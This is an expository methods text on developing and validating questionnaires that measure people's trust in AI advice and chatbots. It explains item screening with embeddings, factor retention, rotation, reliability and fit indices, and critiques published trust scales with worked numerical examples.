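Clarity ratings reveal clumsy sentences, but readers can find a sentence clear and still misunderstand what the researcher meant. All 30 readers approved the item "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account." A person the AI has just told to call an ambulance might agree with the item because the symptoms frighten her, even though she doesn't doubt the advice.

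Cognitive interviews can catch this. The researcher asks people to think aloud as they answer, which shows how they interpret each item. Boateng and colleagues suggest 5 to 15 interviews over two or three rounds, and describe a study of drug users in which seven interviews led the researchers to drop eight items. Interviews take more time than ratings and involve fewer people, but they are probably the better choice for a scale about trust, because "trust", "rely" and "believe" are easy to read but can mean different things to different people.

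### Removing near-duplicates

Researchers can find redundant items by looking at people's answers, since two items with the same meaning correlate very strongly, but this requires a large sample to answer the whole pool. They can also compare the items' wording before anyone has answered, which is how AI-GENIE, the method Kopka and colleagues used, works.

The software turns each item into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then links similar items in a network. It treats two items as duplicates if they have nearly the same links to the rest of the pool, and keeps whichever is less like the other items. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues give the example of "I enjoy social events with lots of people" and "I thrive in large gatherings", which share no important words but mean much the same thing. Finally,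 the software regroups the items 100 times on resampled data and drops any that fall in their usual group fewer than 75 times.

For TAIGHA, this left 28 items in groups that perfectly matched the prompt's categories. But the same prompt had produced the items, and nobody had answered them yet.

The pruning also left some repetition. These are the ten final items, sorted by their wording:

| | Expected effect on health | Feeling |
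|---|---|---|
| Trust | The advice should lead to better health; it will help the respondent make good health decisions. | The respondent feels comfortable about following the advice, feels positive about relying on it, and feels a sense of trust towards it. |
| Distrust | Following the advice could pose health risks. | The respondent feels uncomfortable, distressed, tense or uneasy about the advice (four items). |

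Seven of the ten items are about feelings, and the last four are nearly the same question. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues found similar overlap. They used AI-GENIE to make five personality questionnaires and gave them to 4,964 Americans, whose answers still showed three to five redundancies in each questionnaire.

### Testing TAIGHA on 385 people

Each of 385 UK participants read one of 27 medical scenarios and chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then read advice from OpenAI's o3 model, chose again, and answered the questionnaire on a five-point scale.

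A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers well, scoring 0.98 on the fit index from the first section. A single-factor model fitted worse, although the trust and distrust factors correlated at −0.84. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is anything more than low trust. Loadings in the two-factor model ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and reliability was 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust.

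Trust scores correlated at 0.67 with scores on an older, general survey of trust in automated systems. They correlated only weakly with people's confidence in their own abilities and with how mentally demanding people found the task, which suggests that the scale does not simply measure either of those.

Kopka and colleagues tested whether the scores were related to behaviour in the 146 people whose first choice had differed from the AI's advice. TAIGHA trust scores correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation, and distrust scores at −0.19. Scores on the general survey correlated at 0.24. They take this as evidence that a scale written for health advice works better in that setting. They may be right, but the 95% intervals overlap a lot (0.20 to 0.49 for TAIGHA trust, 0.09 to 0.39 for the general survey), and with 146 people the difference could be due to chance.

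The researchers also made a four-item version, TAIGHA-S, for studies in which trust is a side question. It has one item about expected effects and one about feelings for each of trust and distrust:

- Trust: the advice will help the respondent make good health decisions; the respondent feels positive about relying on it.
- Distrust: following the advice could pose health risks; the respondent feels tense about taking it into account.

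The short scale's reliability was 0.88 for trust and 0.84 for distrust, and its trust score correlated with switching as strongly as the full scale's did (0.35). Two other results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each short subscale correlated at 0.96 with the full one, but the full one includes the same two items, scored from the same people's answers. The fit was perfect, but the model could adjust five numbers (four loadings and the correlation between the factors) to match only six correlations among the four items, so it could hardly have fitted badly.

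### How repeated wording inflates reliability

The earlier formula for the reliability of two items is a special case of one that *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives for any number of items k with an average correlation r:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Suppose a researcher writes five items about believing a chatbot in different situations: when it explains an unfamiliar subject, gives a figure without a source, contradicts the user, summarises the news, or recalls a date. The items correlate at 0.40 on average, so their reliability is 5 × 0.40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77. Another researcher writes "When the chatbot tells me something, I take it to be true" and rewords it four times. These five items correlate at 0.80, so the same formula gives a reliability of 4 ÷ 4.2 = 0.95.

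The rewordings score much higher, although they tell us less. If a respondent takes "true" to mean "sincere", she will probably make the same mistake on all five, and the formula counts that mistake as part of what the scale reliably measures. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* warns that writing one item over and over also produces an excellent model fit, so a good fit does not rule out this problem.

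The TAIGHA trust items correlate at 0.75 on average, which by the formula gives the reported alpha of 0.94. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* cites a recommended maximum of 0.90, because a higher value may mean that some items repeat others. Kopka and colleagues reply that they wanted a brief measure of a narrow attitude, and they acknowledge its limited breadth. That is a fair defence of the trust items, since a person's attitude to one piece of advice is narrow, but it is less convincing for the four items about unease.

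### Similar wording and similar answers

Embeddings contain real information about how people answer questions. In the tests on Americans, the answers fell into the five intended personality traits perfectly for three of the questionnaires and almost perfectly for the other two. But the "Big Five" traits are among the most studied in psychology, and the model's training data probably included many questionnaires about them. Trust in chatbots is a newer subject, so embeddings may be a less reliable substitute for people's answers there.

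Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared the wording of a 50-item personality test with the answers of 874,434 people. Pairs of items with more similar meanings tended to get more similar answers, but the correlation was only 0.46, so similarity in meaning accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how similarly people answered the two items.

Items that describe opposite ends of the same trait are a particular problem. People tend to answer them in opposite ways, but their average similarity was 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for items about entirely different traits. The software would probably rate "I believe the chatbot" and "I doubt the chatbot" as similar because they share a subject and most of their words. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, attribute the problem to features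 of language that all the items share. They subtract the questionnaire's average embedding from each item's embedding, which restores some of the missing negative correlations.

Answers to different questions can also correlate for reasons unrelated to wording. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed a single factor in patients' answers but not in the embeddings, presumably because the same people suffer from both. They also report a test of statistical models for a questionnaire about character strengths. Every model that fitted the embeddings also fitted people's answers, but about half of those that didn't fit the embeddings fitted the answers too. If that holds more widely, embeddings are better for identifying promising structures than for rejecting them.

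If language models play the respondents instead of people, their answers can repeat the mistake that the trial is meant to catch. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of such simulated respondents, found that they tended to give similarly worded items the same answer even when the items belonged to different subscales, which inflated the correlations between the subscales.

### How belief can drop out of a trust scale

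None of the ten TAIGHA items measures whether the respondent believes what the AI said about the symptoms. One begins with "I believe", but the belief is that the advice will be useful. This follows from the prompt, which defined trust as a willingness to follow advice. If the AI tells a man to call an ambulance, he may believe every word yet score high on distrust because he feels tense and distressed. Another may follow advice to see a doctor as a harmless precaution while doubting the AI's explanation. Kopka and colleagues set out to measure readiness to follow advice, so the omission isn't a failure given their aim. But researchers can learn little about epistemic trust from the scale.

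Even if a pool includes items about belief, screening can remove them. Suppose there are ten items, eight about comfort and usefulness and two about believing the output. The eight correlate at 0.70 with one another, the two at 0.60, and items from different groups at 0.40. Researchers often drop the items that correlate least with the total of the others. That correlation is about 0.80 for each comfort item and 0.51 for each belief item, so this rule would remove the belief items. Reliability would rise from 0.94 to 0.95, but the scale would no longer measure belief. If the pool had contained eight belief items and two comfort items, with the same pattern of correlations, the rule would have removed the comfort items instead. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* criticises the habit of choosing items mainly for their internal consistency.

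Automatic screening based on embeddings can have the same effect. For *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) had language models write 32,000 personality items in sets of 80, with 20 items on each of four intended topics, and then screened the same sets using five different embedding models. A common screening method removed every item from 119 of 1,596 topics with one embedding model, but from only 27 of 1,600 with another. On average, the surviving items matched the intended grouping better than the full sets had, so the usual summary figure could improve while a topic disappeared. When Brooks assembled 40-item drafts for expert review, drafts based on different embedding models typically had only six items in common. No people answered these items, so the study cannot show which selection was best, but it does show that the selection can depend heavily on the embedding model, which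 few readers of a finished scale would think to ask about.

To guard against this, a researcher can decide before drafting how many items must be about believing the output and which situations they must cover. After each round of cuts, she should count these items and write new ones if too few are left.

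## Finding how many dimensions the answers contain

Researchers use exploratory factor analysis (EFA) to explore how many factors underlie people's answers and what those factors are, without fixing either in advance. A researcher who writes items about competence and warmth may expect two factors, but respondents may treat the two as one or draw a distinction the researcher didn't plan.

The researcher calculates the correlations between items, computes eigenvalues from them, decides how many factors to keep, rotates the factors to make them easier to interpret, and names them. Deciding how many factors to keep causes the most trouble. *Exploratory factor analysis*, by Goretzko, Pham and Bühner, reviews ten years of psychological studies and warns that the outcome depends heavily on the settings a researcher chooses.

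### Correlations and eigenvalues

Suppose several hundred people answer six items about a chatbot, three about believing its answers and three about feeling close to it. The items correlate at 0.6 within each set and 0.2 between sets. The correlation matrix is the table of these correlations, with a row and a column for each item.

An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the answers one combination of the items captures. Put every item on a scale where its variance is 1, so that the six have a total variance of 6, and add the six answers together. The variance of the sum is the items' own variances plus twice the correlation of every pair. There are six pairs within the sets and nine between them, so the first eigenvalue is

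(6 + 2 × (6 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.2)) ÷ 6 = 2.8.

The division by 6 adjusts for the number of items in the sum. No other way of weighting the items gives a higher figure. The second eigenvalue belongs to the best combination that is uncorrelated with the first, which here is the belief items minus the closeness items. The correlations between the sets now count negatively:

(6 + 2 × (6 × 0.6 − 9 × 0.2)) ÷ 6 = 1.6.

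The second eigenvalue is fairly large because some people believe the chatbot more than they feel close to it, and others the reverse. The remaining four eigenvalues come from differences between items in the same set, and each is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. All six add up to 6, so the first two add up to 6 − 4 × 0.4 = 4.4 and account for 4.4 ÷ 6 = 73% of the variance.

The simplest rule, the Kaiser rule, keeps one factor for every eigenvalue above 1. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) gives the rationale that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single item. In the example, the rule correctly keeps two factors.

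If the correlation between the sets rises to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 3.7, 0.7 and four of 0.4, so the rule gives one factor. But the items still form two sets, since every belief item correlates more strongly with the other belief items than with any closeness item. The correlation between the two factors has risen from 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33 to 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, so people who believe the chatbot now usually feel close to it too, though not always.

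With three items in each set, the rule stops finding the second factor once the factors correlate above 0.67. The limit would be 0.80 with five items in each set and 0.90 with ten. So the number of factors found depends partly on how many items the researcher wrote.

The rule can also give too many factors. Twenty unrelated items would all have eigenvalues of exactly 1 in an infinite population, but in any real sample, chance pushes several above 1. *Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) cites a simulation in which the rule overestimated the number of factors in 90% of 10,000 data sets. The rule remains popular. Cosemans and colleagues cite a review in which 55% of studies used it.

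### Comparing the answers with random numbers

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cut-off of 1 with one that allows for chance. The researcher generates, say, 100 sets of random numbers with as many respondents and items as the real data, and calculates the eigenvalues of each set. The researcher keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than the average, or the 95th percentile, of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random sets.

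*Measurement of psychological inflexibility* reports a first eigenvalue of 4.42 and a second of 0.72 in a sample of 786 people. The second was well below the average second eigenvalue from random data, 1.08, so the researchers kept one factor.

That version of parallel analysis would also give one factor in the invented example with the higher correlation, because the second eigenvalue there is only 0.7. Another version first removes the variance that each item does not share with the others. This is 0.4 per item in the example, so every eigenvalue falls by 0.4, to 3.3, 0.3 and four zeros. Random data share almost no variance across items, so in a sample of 500 their second eigenvalue would be only about 0.1. The example's second eigenvalue of 0.3 is higher than that, so this version keeps the second factor.

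*Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale* reports eigenvalues that look like the second kind, with random values far below 1:

| Factor | Real data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.97 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Parallel analysis supported four factors, whereas a cut-off of 1 applied to the same figures would have kept two. Two researchers can therefore both report using parallel analysis and still disagree about how many factors the same answers contain. Cosemans and colleagues chose the first version for their simulations because it had often outperformed the second.

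### Treating the items as a network

Golino and Epskamp proposed exploratory graph analysis (EGA), which uses a network of items instead of eigenvalues. EGA draws each item as a point and links two items according to their partial correlation, the correlation that remains when all the other items are held constant.

Partial correlations make groups easier to see. In the invented example, where the ordinary correlations are 0.6 within a set and 0.5 between sets, the partial correlations are 0.28 and 0.10, so the links within a set are nearly three times as strong as those between sets. EGA then shrinks the links, setting the weakest to zero, and searches for clusters with an algorithm based on random walks. A random walk from item to item follows strong links more often than weak ones, so it tends to stay inside one cluster for a while. The number of clusters is the estimated number of factors,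 and each item's cluster indicates which factor the item belongs to.

To compare the methods, Golino and Epskamp simulated 32,000 data sets in which they knew the true number of factors. These are the percentages of data sets in which three of the methods found the right number when there were two factors, correlating at 0.7, with five items each:

| Respondents | Eigenvalue above 1 | Parallel analysis | EGA |
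|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 64% | 67% |
| 500 | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Golino and Epskamp probably got the zeros because they applied the rule to eigenvalues that exclude the unshared variance, which makes a cut-off of 1 much stricter. With that variance included, five items per factor should be enough for the rule to find two factors up to a correlation of 0.80 between them. In the data sets with ten items per factor, the rule found both factors at least 97% of the time.

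Parallel analysis had more trouble with four factors. When the factors correlated at 0.5, with five items each and 500 respondents, it found the correct number 61% of the time, while EGA did so more than 99% of the time. The simulated items had only two possible answers, so the exact percentages may not apply to five-point trust scales. EGA's inventors ran this test, but Cosemans and colleagues ran their own simulations and found EGA the most accurate in most cases.

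A bigger gap for trust research is that every data set in Golino and Epskamp's simulation had two or four factors, so the simulation cannot show how often a method splits one factor into two. Cosemans and colleagues point out that EGA's original clustering algorithm penalises single-cluster solutions, which later versions try to correct. Many trust studies are designed to find out whether trust in a chatbot is one thing or several, so a method that is good at finding two factors is only helpful if it can also find one.

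The best number of factors may depend on the goal. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue that finding the approximately correct number of factors and finding the number most likely to reappear in new data are separate goals, which often lead to different numbers. For example, a small factor can be real but too weak to appear in the next sample.

### Rotating and naming the factors

Once the researcher has chosen the number of factors, the analysis produces loadings, but the first set is usually hard to interpret. In the invented example with the lower correlation, all six items load at 0.632 on the first factor. On the second, the belief items load at 0.447 and the closeness items at −0.447. A researcher might call the first factor general trust and the second a preference for believing over feeling close.

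Rotation describes the same answers differently. If the researcher allows the factors to correlate, each item loads at 0.775 on a factor for its own set and at zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.33. Both descriptions reproduce the original correlations:

| | Within a set | Between sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 0.632² + 0.447² = 0.6 | 0.632² − 0.447² = 0.2 |
| After rotation | 0.775² = 0.6 | 0.775 × 0.33 × 0.775 = 0.2 |

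Researchers therefore cannot tell from the answers which description is true. They prefer the second because each item then belongs to one factor. They can also rotate the factors while keeping them uncorrelated, and each item then loads at about 0.76 on its own factor and 0.13 on the other. Letting the factors correlate usually makes more sense for trust, since people who find a chatbot competent are likely to feel more comfortable with it.

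Finally, the researcher reads the items with the highest loadings on each factor and chooses a name.

### The Trust-In-LLMs Index

In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri, Golino and Stella developed a short scale for trust in large language models (LLMs). Like Kopka and colleagues, they started from McAllister's division of trust into cognitive and affective parts. They combined it with the "trust equation", a formula from a book on professional advisers that breaks trust down into credibility, reliability, intimacy and self-orientation. They wrote eight items, four for cognitive trust and four for affective trust.

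Before any people were surveyed, GPT-4 produced 800 sets of answers while playing Americans of different ages, incomes and levels of education. The eigenvalue rule indicated two factors in these answers and parallel analysis indicated three. But the prompt also told GPT-4 how far each invented person should trust LLMs. That instruction alone would tend to make answers to the items rise and fall together, so the trial is poor evidence about how trust is organised in people.

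The researchers then surveyed 1,000 Americans between May and August 2024. Only 521 had ever used an LLM, and the team randomly divided these users into 260 for the exploratory analysis and 261 for a later test of the result. These are the loadings from the first round, leaving out any below 0.3:

| Item, in short | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feels at ease with LLMs and shares ideas freely | 0.50 | 0.33 | Dropped |
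| 2. Would be dismayed if interactions suddenly stopped | 0.88 | | Kept |
| 3. Expects a caring response to worries about wellbeing | 0.86 | | Kept |
| 4. Invests plenty of time in improving prompts | 0.86 | | Kept |
| 5. LLMs are mostly competent and precise, without hallucinations | 0.40 | 0.43 | Dropped |
| 6. LLMs will not make the job harder through careless work | | 0.69 | Kept |
| 7. Trusts the results overall but always has the last word | | 0.76 | Kept |
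| 8. Trusts LLMs more than other people | 0.34 | 0.51 | Kept |

The methods for choosing the number of factors gave different results. Parallel analysis and EGA indicated two factors, while two older methods, very simple structure and minimum average partial, indicated one. A measure of misfit was lower for two factors (0.077) than for one (0.115), but a second factor gives the model more numbers to adjust, which this measure only partly corrects for.

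The two methods that found a single factor provide only weak evidence for it. In the simulation by Golino and Epskamp, both methods almost never detected two factors when the factors correlated at 0.7, each had five items, and there were at least 500 respondents. The factors here correlated even more strongly, at 0.77, and had fewer items. The results favoring two factors are not decisive either, because the simulation did not test data with only one factor. De Duro and colleagues also showed that their grouping did better than random divisions of the items into two groups, but this does not show that two groups are better than one.

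They acknowledged that the data alone did not point to a clear number of dimensions, and they chose two partly because McAllister's theory has two. That is a legitimate reason for choosing a model. But they also present the division into affective and cognitive trust as their key result, and because they used the theory to reach that result, it cannot give the theory much independent support.

Next they dropped item 5 and then item 1, because each loaded on both factors. Item 5, about competence and hallucinations, is the only one that directly describes whether the output is correct. It was not a bad measure of what the items have in common. Using its two loadings and the correlation between the factors, the factors together account for

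0.40² + 0.43² + 2 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.77 = 0.61,

or 61% of the variation in the answers to it. De Duro and colleagues call the item redundant, meaning that the others already contain its information. But their own check for redundancy had flagged none of the eight items. Loading on two factors is a different problem from repeating another item, and it can happen precisely because an item is close to the centre of the construct. Removing such items makes the remaining factors look tidier than people's attitudes may be.

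The final scale has two factors with three items each, which the researchers named "closeness with LLMs" (reliability 0.89) and "reliance on LLMs" (reliability 0.78). Neither name fits all its items. One closeness item is about spending hours improving prompts, which someone might do because the system keeps getting things wrong. The reliance items measure attitudes to the system's competence rather than whether people act on its output, and one of them is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine".

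Like the earlier invented item about trusting ChatGPT because the university approved it, this statement covers two things at once. Its second half suggests caution, yet agreeing with the statement counts as more trust. People and GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers, and De Duro and colleagues suspect this is because people responded mainly to the first half while GPT-4 responded to the whole sentence.

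### How far closeness and reliance differ

If closeness and reliance are distinct, they should relate differently to other things about a person. The researchers tested this with personality questionnaires, and with a program that estimated distress from the emotions people listed. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation based on ranks that usually comes out lower than the ordinary kind:

| | Closeness | Reliance |
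|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Depression | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Stress | −0.13 | −0.15 |

The two columns are nearly the same. De Duro and colleagues highlight a difference in cognitive flexibility, a person's ability to adapt their thinking, which correlated significantly with reliance and not with closeness. But the correlation with reliance was only 0.07, and finding one significant correlation and one non-significant one doesn't establish that the two differ. Anxiety also correlated significantly with reliance (−0.11) but not with closeness. Younger people and men scored higher on both factors. In the half of the sample reserved for confirming the structure, closeness and reliance correlated at 0.94, so few people could score high on one and low on the other.

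The researchers also compared users with the 479 people who had never used an LLM. Users averaged a total of 14.55 on the six items and non-users averaged 7.42. The lowest possible total is 6. The researchers treat this gap as a difference in trust, but much of it probably comes from how the questions are worded, because someone who has never used an LLM cannot truthfully say that she spends plenty of time on her prompts or would miss her interactions. She might still trust an LLM's answer if a friend read it to her.

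### Adapting a questionnaire about automation

A researcher can reuse a questionnaire made for other machines and test whether its items still fall into the same groups when people answer about generative AI. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, published in 2019, has 19 items in six groups: reliability and competence, understandability and predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, a general propensity to trust, and trust in the system itself. Körber tested it mainly on automated driving.

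Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the black box*, adapted it to generative AI and gave it to 2,169 adults. The original structure did not fit the data, and an exploratory analysis instead produced three factors, which they named competence and reliability, familiarity, and caution and uncertainty awareness. They call the new version the TiAI scale.

The failure of Körber's six groups does not show that people trust generative AI differently from other machines, because the evidence for those groups was already weak. An expert review of the questionnaire, HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), found that it met eight of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. Körber did not follow the exploratory analysis with a test of the structure, the first sample had fewer than ten people per item, and two items were added after the analysis. The groups about developers and familiarity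 have only two items each. The six groups might have failed in a new sample of drivers too. To attribute the failure to the technology, a researcher would need to give the car and chatbot versions of the questionnaire to similar people and find that the structure held only for cars.

### Whether caution differs from distrust

Alon and colleagues argue that the negatively worded items reflect a coherent tendency to verify what the AI produces, not merely distrust. On this view, a person can be both confident in ChatGPT and careful with it, and reverse-scoring these items would wrongly count her caution as a lack of trust.

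As support, they report that reliability was higher when the items kept their original direction. This cannot be true of the caution items alone if all of them were flipped. Flipping two items leaves the correlation between them unchanged, because someone who scored high on both now scores low on both. If four caution items correlate at 0.5, their reliability is 4 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80 in either direction. Direction affects reliability only if a researcher flips some of the items and not others, or combines them with items from another factor.

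Suppose the total score adds four competence items, which also correlate at 0.5 with one another, and that competence and caution items correlate at 0.1. The reliability of the eight-item total then depends on how the researcher scores caution:

| Caution items | Average correlation over all 28 pairs | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction | (12 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.1) ÷ 28 = 0.27 | 0.75 |
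| All flipped | (12 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.1) ÷ 28 = 0.16 | 0.60 |

A difference like this would mean that cautious people are slightly more confident in the system, which is evidence against treating caution as low trust. It would not prove that confidence and caution are two separate attitudes, because some respondents tend to agree with any statement, and that alone can make both scores rise together. The correlation between the two factors would be more informative than either reliability.

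Alon and colleagues also found that experience with generative AI predicted competence and familiarity scores but had a weaker association with caution. If caution were the opposite of confidence, experience should lower one about as much as it raises the other. This is a better argument that caution is a separate dimension, but the association could also be weaker because the caution items are less precise. If the reliability of the caution score were 0.60 and that of the competence score 0.90, random error alone would make the correlation with caution about 18% smaller than the correlation with competence.

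The wording of the items is also a problem. Körber's questionnaire includes the statements that a malfunction is likely, that the system might make sporadic errors, that it reacts unpredictably, and that one should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems. Only the last is about how to behave, and none mentions checking an answer. A prudent person could agree with the first three, but so could someone who simply distrusts the system. To tell the two apart, a questionnaire would need items such as "I compare the chatbot's answers with another source" alongside items such as "I expect the chatbot to mislead me". If people often agreed with the first and rejected the second, that would be good evidence that caution is a separate attitude from distrust.

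Alon and colleagues say that the scale measures "calibrated reliance". Calibration means that trust matches accuracy, but a questionnaire doesn't record how often the AI was right. A user who scores high on both competence and caution may be well calibrated, or may be checking the AI's correct answers, which were almost all of them, and accepting the few wrong ones.

### Familiarity and trust

Familiarity belongs in trust even less than caution does. Körber's two familiarity items are statements that the respondent already knows similar systems and has already used them. A lawyer who has used ChatGPT every day for two years can agree with both even if she stopped believing its citations after the first month. By the test used earlier for social influence and control, familiarity is a possible cause of trust rather than a part of it, because it can change while willingness to believe stays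 the same.

Experience with generative AI unsurprisingly predicted familiarity scores, since the two measures cover nearly the same information, so we can learn little about trust from this result. If familiarity were averaged into a trust score, the score could also rise without any change in belief, as happened with user control in the earlier example.

The three factors came from the same 2,169 people whose answers had not fitted the original six. With a sample this large, chance alone is unlikely to have produced the grouping, but sample size does not correct for choices made in the analysis, such as how many factors to keep. Those choices need to be tested on a different group of people.

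### How the starting items limit the factors

Exploratory analysis can only group the items that people answered, so it cannot find a dimension of trust that no item measures. If we remove the three closeness items from the invented example, the remaining three have eigenvalues of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and every rule gives one factor, even though the respondents feel as close to the chatbot as before. If we then add three items about whether the subscription is good value, which correlate at 0.6 with one another and not at all with the belief items, a second eigenvalue of 2.2 appears. The analysis now gives two factors, one of which has nothing to do with trust.

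The two published scales differ in the same way. Their factors follow the subjects of the items with which each team began:

| Subject | Trust-In-LLMs Index | Körber's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | Yes | No |
| Competence or reliability | Yes | Yes |
| Expecting errors or surprises | No | Yes |
| Earlier use of similar systems | No | Yes |
| The developers' intentions | No | Yes |

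De Duro and colleagues could not have found a caution factor with their eight items, and an adaptation that stays close to Körber's items cannot produce a closeness factor. The studies therefore do not contradict each other about whether caution or closeness is part of trust.

A factor needs several items that vary together, so a dimension with only one item in the pool can disappear into a general factor. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents the PT-LLM-8, a short scale for LLMs that gives one overall score and refers researchers to the individual items for specific dimensions. Such a scale can be a sensible summary, but a good fit for one factor would not show that people fail to distinguish, say, an LLM's accuracy from its fairness. They might distinguish the two clearly if each had four items.

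Both item pools contain little about epistemic trust. Körber's items include "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", and the Trust-In-LLMs Index mentions trusting the results, but neither has an item solely about whether the respondent believes what the system says. Without a group of such items, no method of counting factors could have found a separate dimension of belief.

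## Confirming the dimensions and checking reliability

Researchers usually use confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) to check the factors from an exploratory analysis on a new group of people. They state beforehand which items belong to which factor, then test how well that structure fits the new answers. They also check how reliable each factor's score is and whether the factors differ enough to be scored separately. The Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS), which its developers tried on nearly 3,000 people in China and the United States, is a useful example, partly because several of its published reliability figures are wrong.

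### Why new people are needed

Suppose 20 draft items all have a true correlation of 0.40 with the attitude a researcher wants to measure. She tests them on 100 people and keeps the item with the highest correlation. In a sample of that size, chance typically moves a correlation about 0.08 up or down, so the highest of the 20 will be roughly 0.56. Among new people, that item's correlation will probably fall back towards 0.40. With 1,500 people, the highest would be only about 0.44, so a large sample removes most of the overestimate.

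A large sample doesn't undo choices such as dropping every item that spoiled a four-factor solution, though. Only new answers can test those.

*Beyond AI Literacy* describes a scale for reliance on generative AI. In an exploratory analysis of 800 responses from people solving a problem with AI, its developers found four factors: reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. They tested these factors on 730 held-back responses, and again on 1,173 responses from a different activity. The second test is stricter, because the held-back responses share any peculiarities of the original task. De Duro and colleagues tested the Trust-In-LLMs Index only on a held-back half of their sample.

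The test is also much weaker if the researcher adjusts the model after seeing the new answers. Campbell and colleagues dropped three statements from the ETMCQ and linked five pairs of similar ones to improve the fit. This made their analysis exploratory again, so the improved model needed to be tested on another sample.

### How the model makes predictions

An exploratory analysis lets every item load on every factor, whereas in CFA the researcher sets most of the loadings to zero. With the six invented items from the previous section, three about believing a chatbot and three about feeling close to it, she might allow the belief items to load only on a belief factor and the closeness items only on a closeness factor. Software then searches for the loadings and the correlation between the factors that most closely reproduce the observed correlations among the items.

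These zeros make the model testable. The 22 items of HAITS have 231 correlations, and a four-factor model has to reproduce them all with 28 numbers: 22 loadings and six correlations between factors. The difference, 203, is the model's degrees of freedom (df). The more degrees of freedom a model has, the more ways it can fail to fit the data. The model for the four-item TAIGHA-S had only one.

The basic measure of misfit is chi-square (χ²). If a model is exactly right, its chi-square averages about the same as its degrees of freedom. If the model is wrong, chi-square grows with the number of respondents, so in a large sample even a trivial error leads to rejection. Researchers therefore rely mostly on indices that describe how badly a model fits. Liu, Liu and Okech (2026), in *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*, give the formulas for the three most common ones. In slightly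 simplified form, with N for the number of respondents:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) ÷ (χ² − df of the baseline)

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) ÷ (N × df))

SRMR = √(average squared difference between observed and predicted correlations)

The comparative fit index (CFI), which earlier sections called the fit index, compares the model with a baseline in which no items correlate. Its best possible value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so it penalises a model for estimating extra parameters. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical error in a predicted correlation. For both RMSEA and SRMR, 0 is best.

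Most researchers judge all three fit indices by cut-offs that Hu and Bentler proposed in 1999: a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08. *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) reports that Hu and Bentler's article had more than 95,000 citations.

### A wrong model that fits

The six invented items show how far these cut-offs can mislead. Suppose 500 people answer them, and the items correlate at 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between sets. There are two factors, correlating at 0.83. A researcher who fits a single factor gets a chi-square of 69.6 with 9 degrees of freedom, against 1,356.8 with 15 for the baseline:

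CFI = 1 − (69.6 − 9) ÷ (1,356.8 − 15) = 0.955

RMSEA = √((69.6 − 9) ÷ (500 × 9)) = 0.116

The single-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.54 for every pair of items, which is 0.06 too low within sets and 0.04 too high between them, so the SRMR is 0.049. This wrong model passes on CFI and SRMR but fails badly on RMSEA.

Now suppose the items are noisier, so that every correlation is half as large: 0.3 within sets and 0.25 between them. The factors still correlate at 0.83, and a single factor is just as wrong as before, but the indices no longer reveal it:

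| One-factor model, 500 people | Precise items | Noisy items |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (9 df) | 69.6 | 7.8 |
| CFI | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| RMSEA | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| SRMR | 0.049 | 0.024 |

A careless questionnaire can therefore get a better fit than a careful one. Groskurth and colleagues found the same tendency in nearly six million simulated data sets. They fitted one-factor models to answers that came from two factors, which correlated at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The fit indices got worse as the correlation between the factors fell. But stronger loadings also worsened RMSEA and SRMR for the same wrong model, and the estimation method affected the indices too. Across the wrong models, the indices were often more closely related to such side conditions than to the size of the error.

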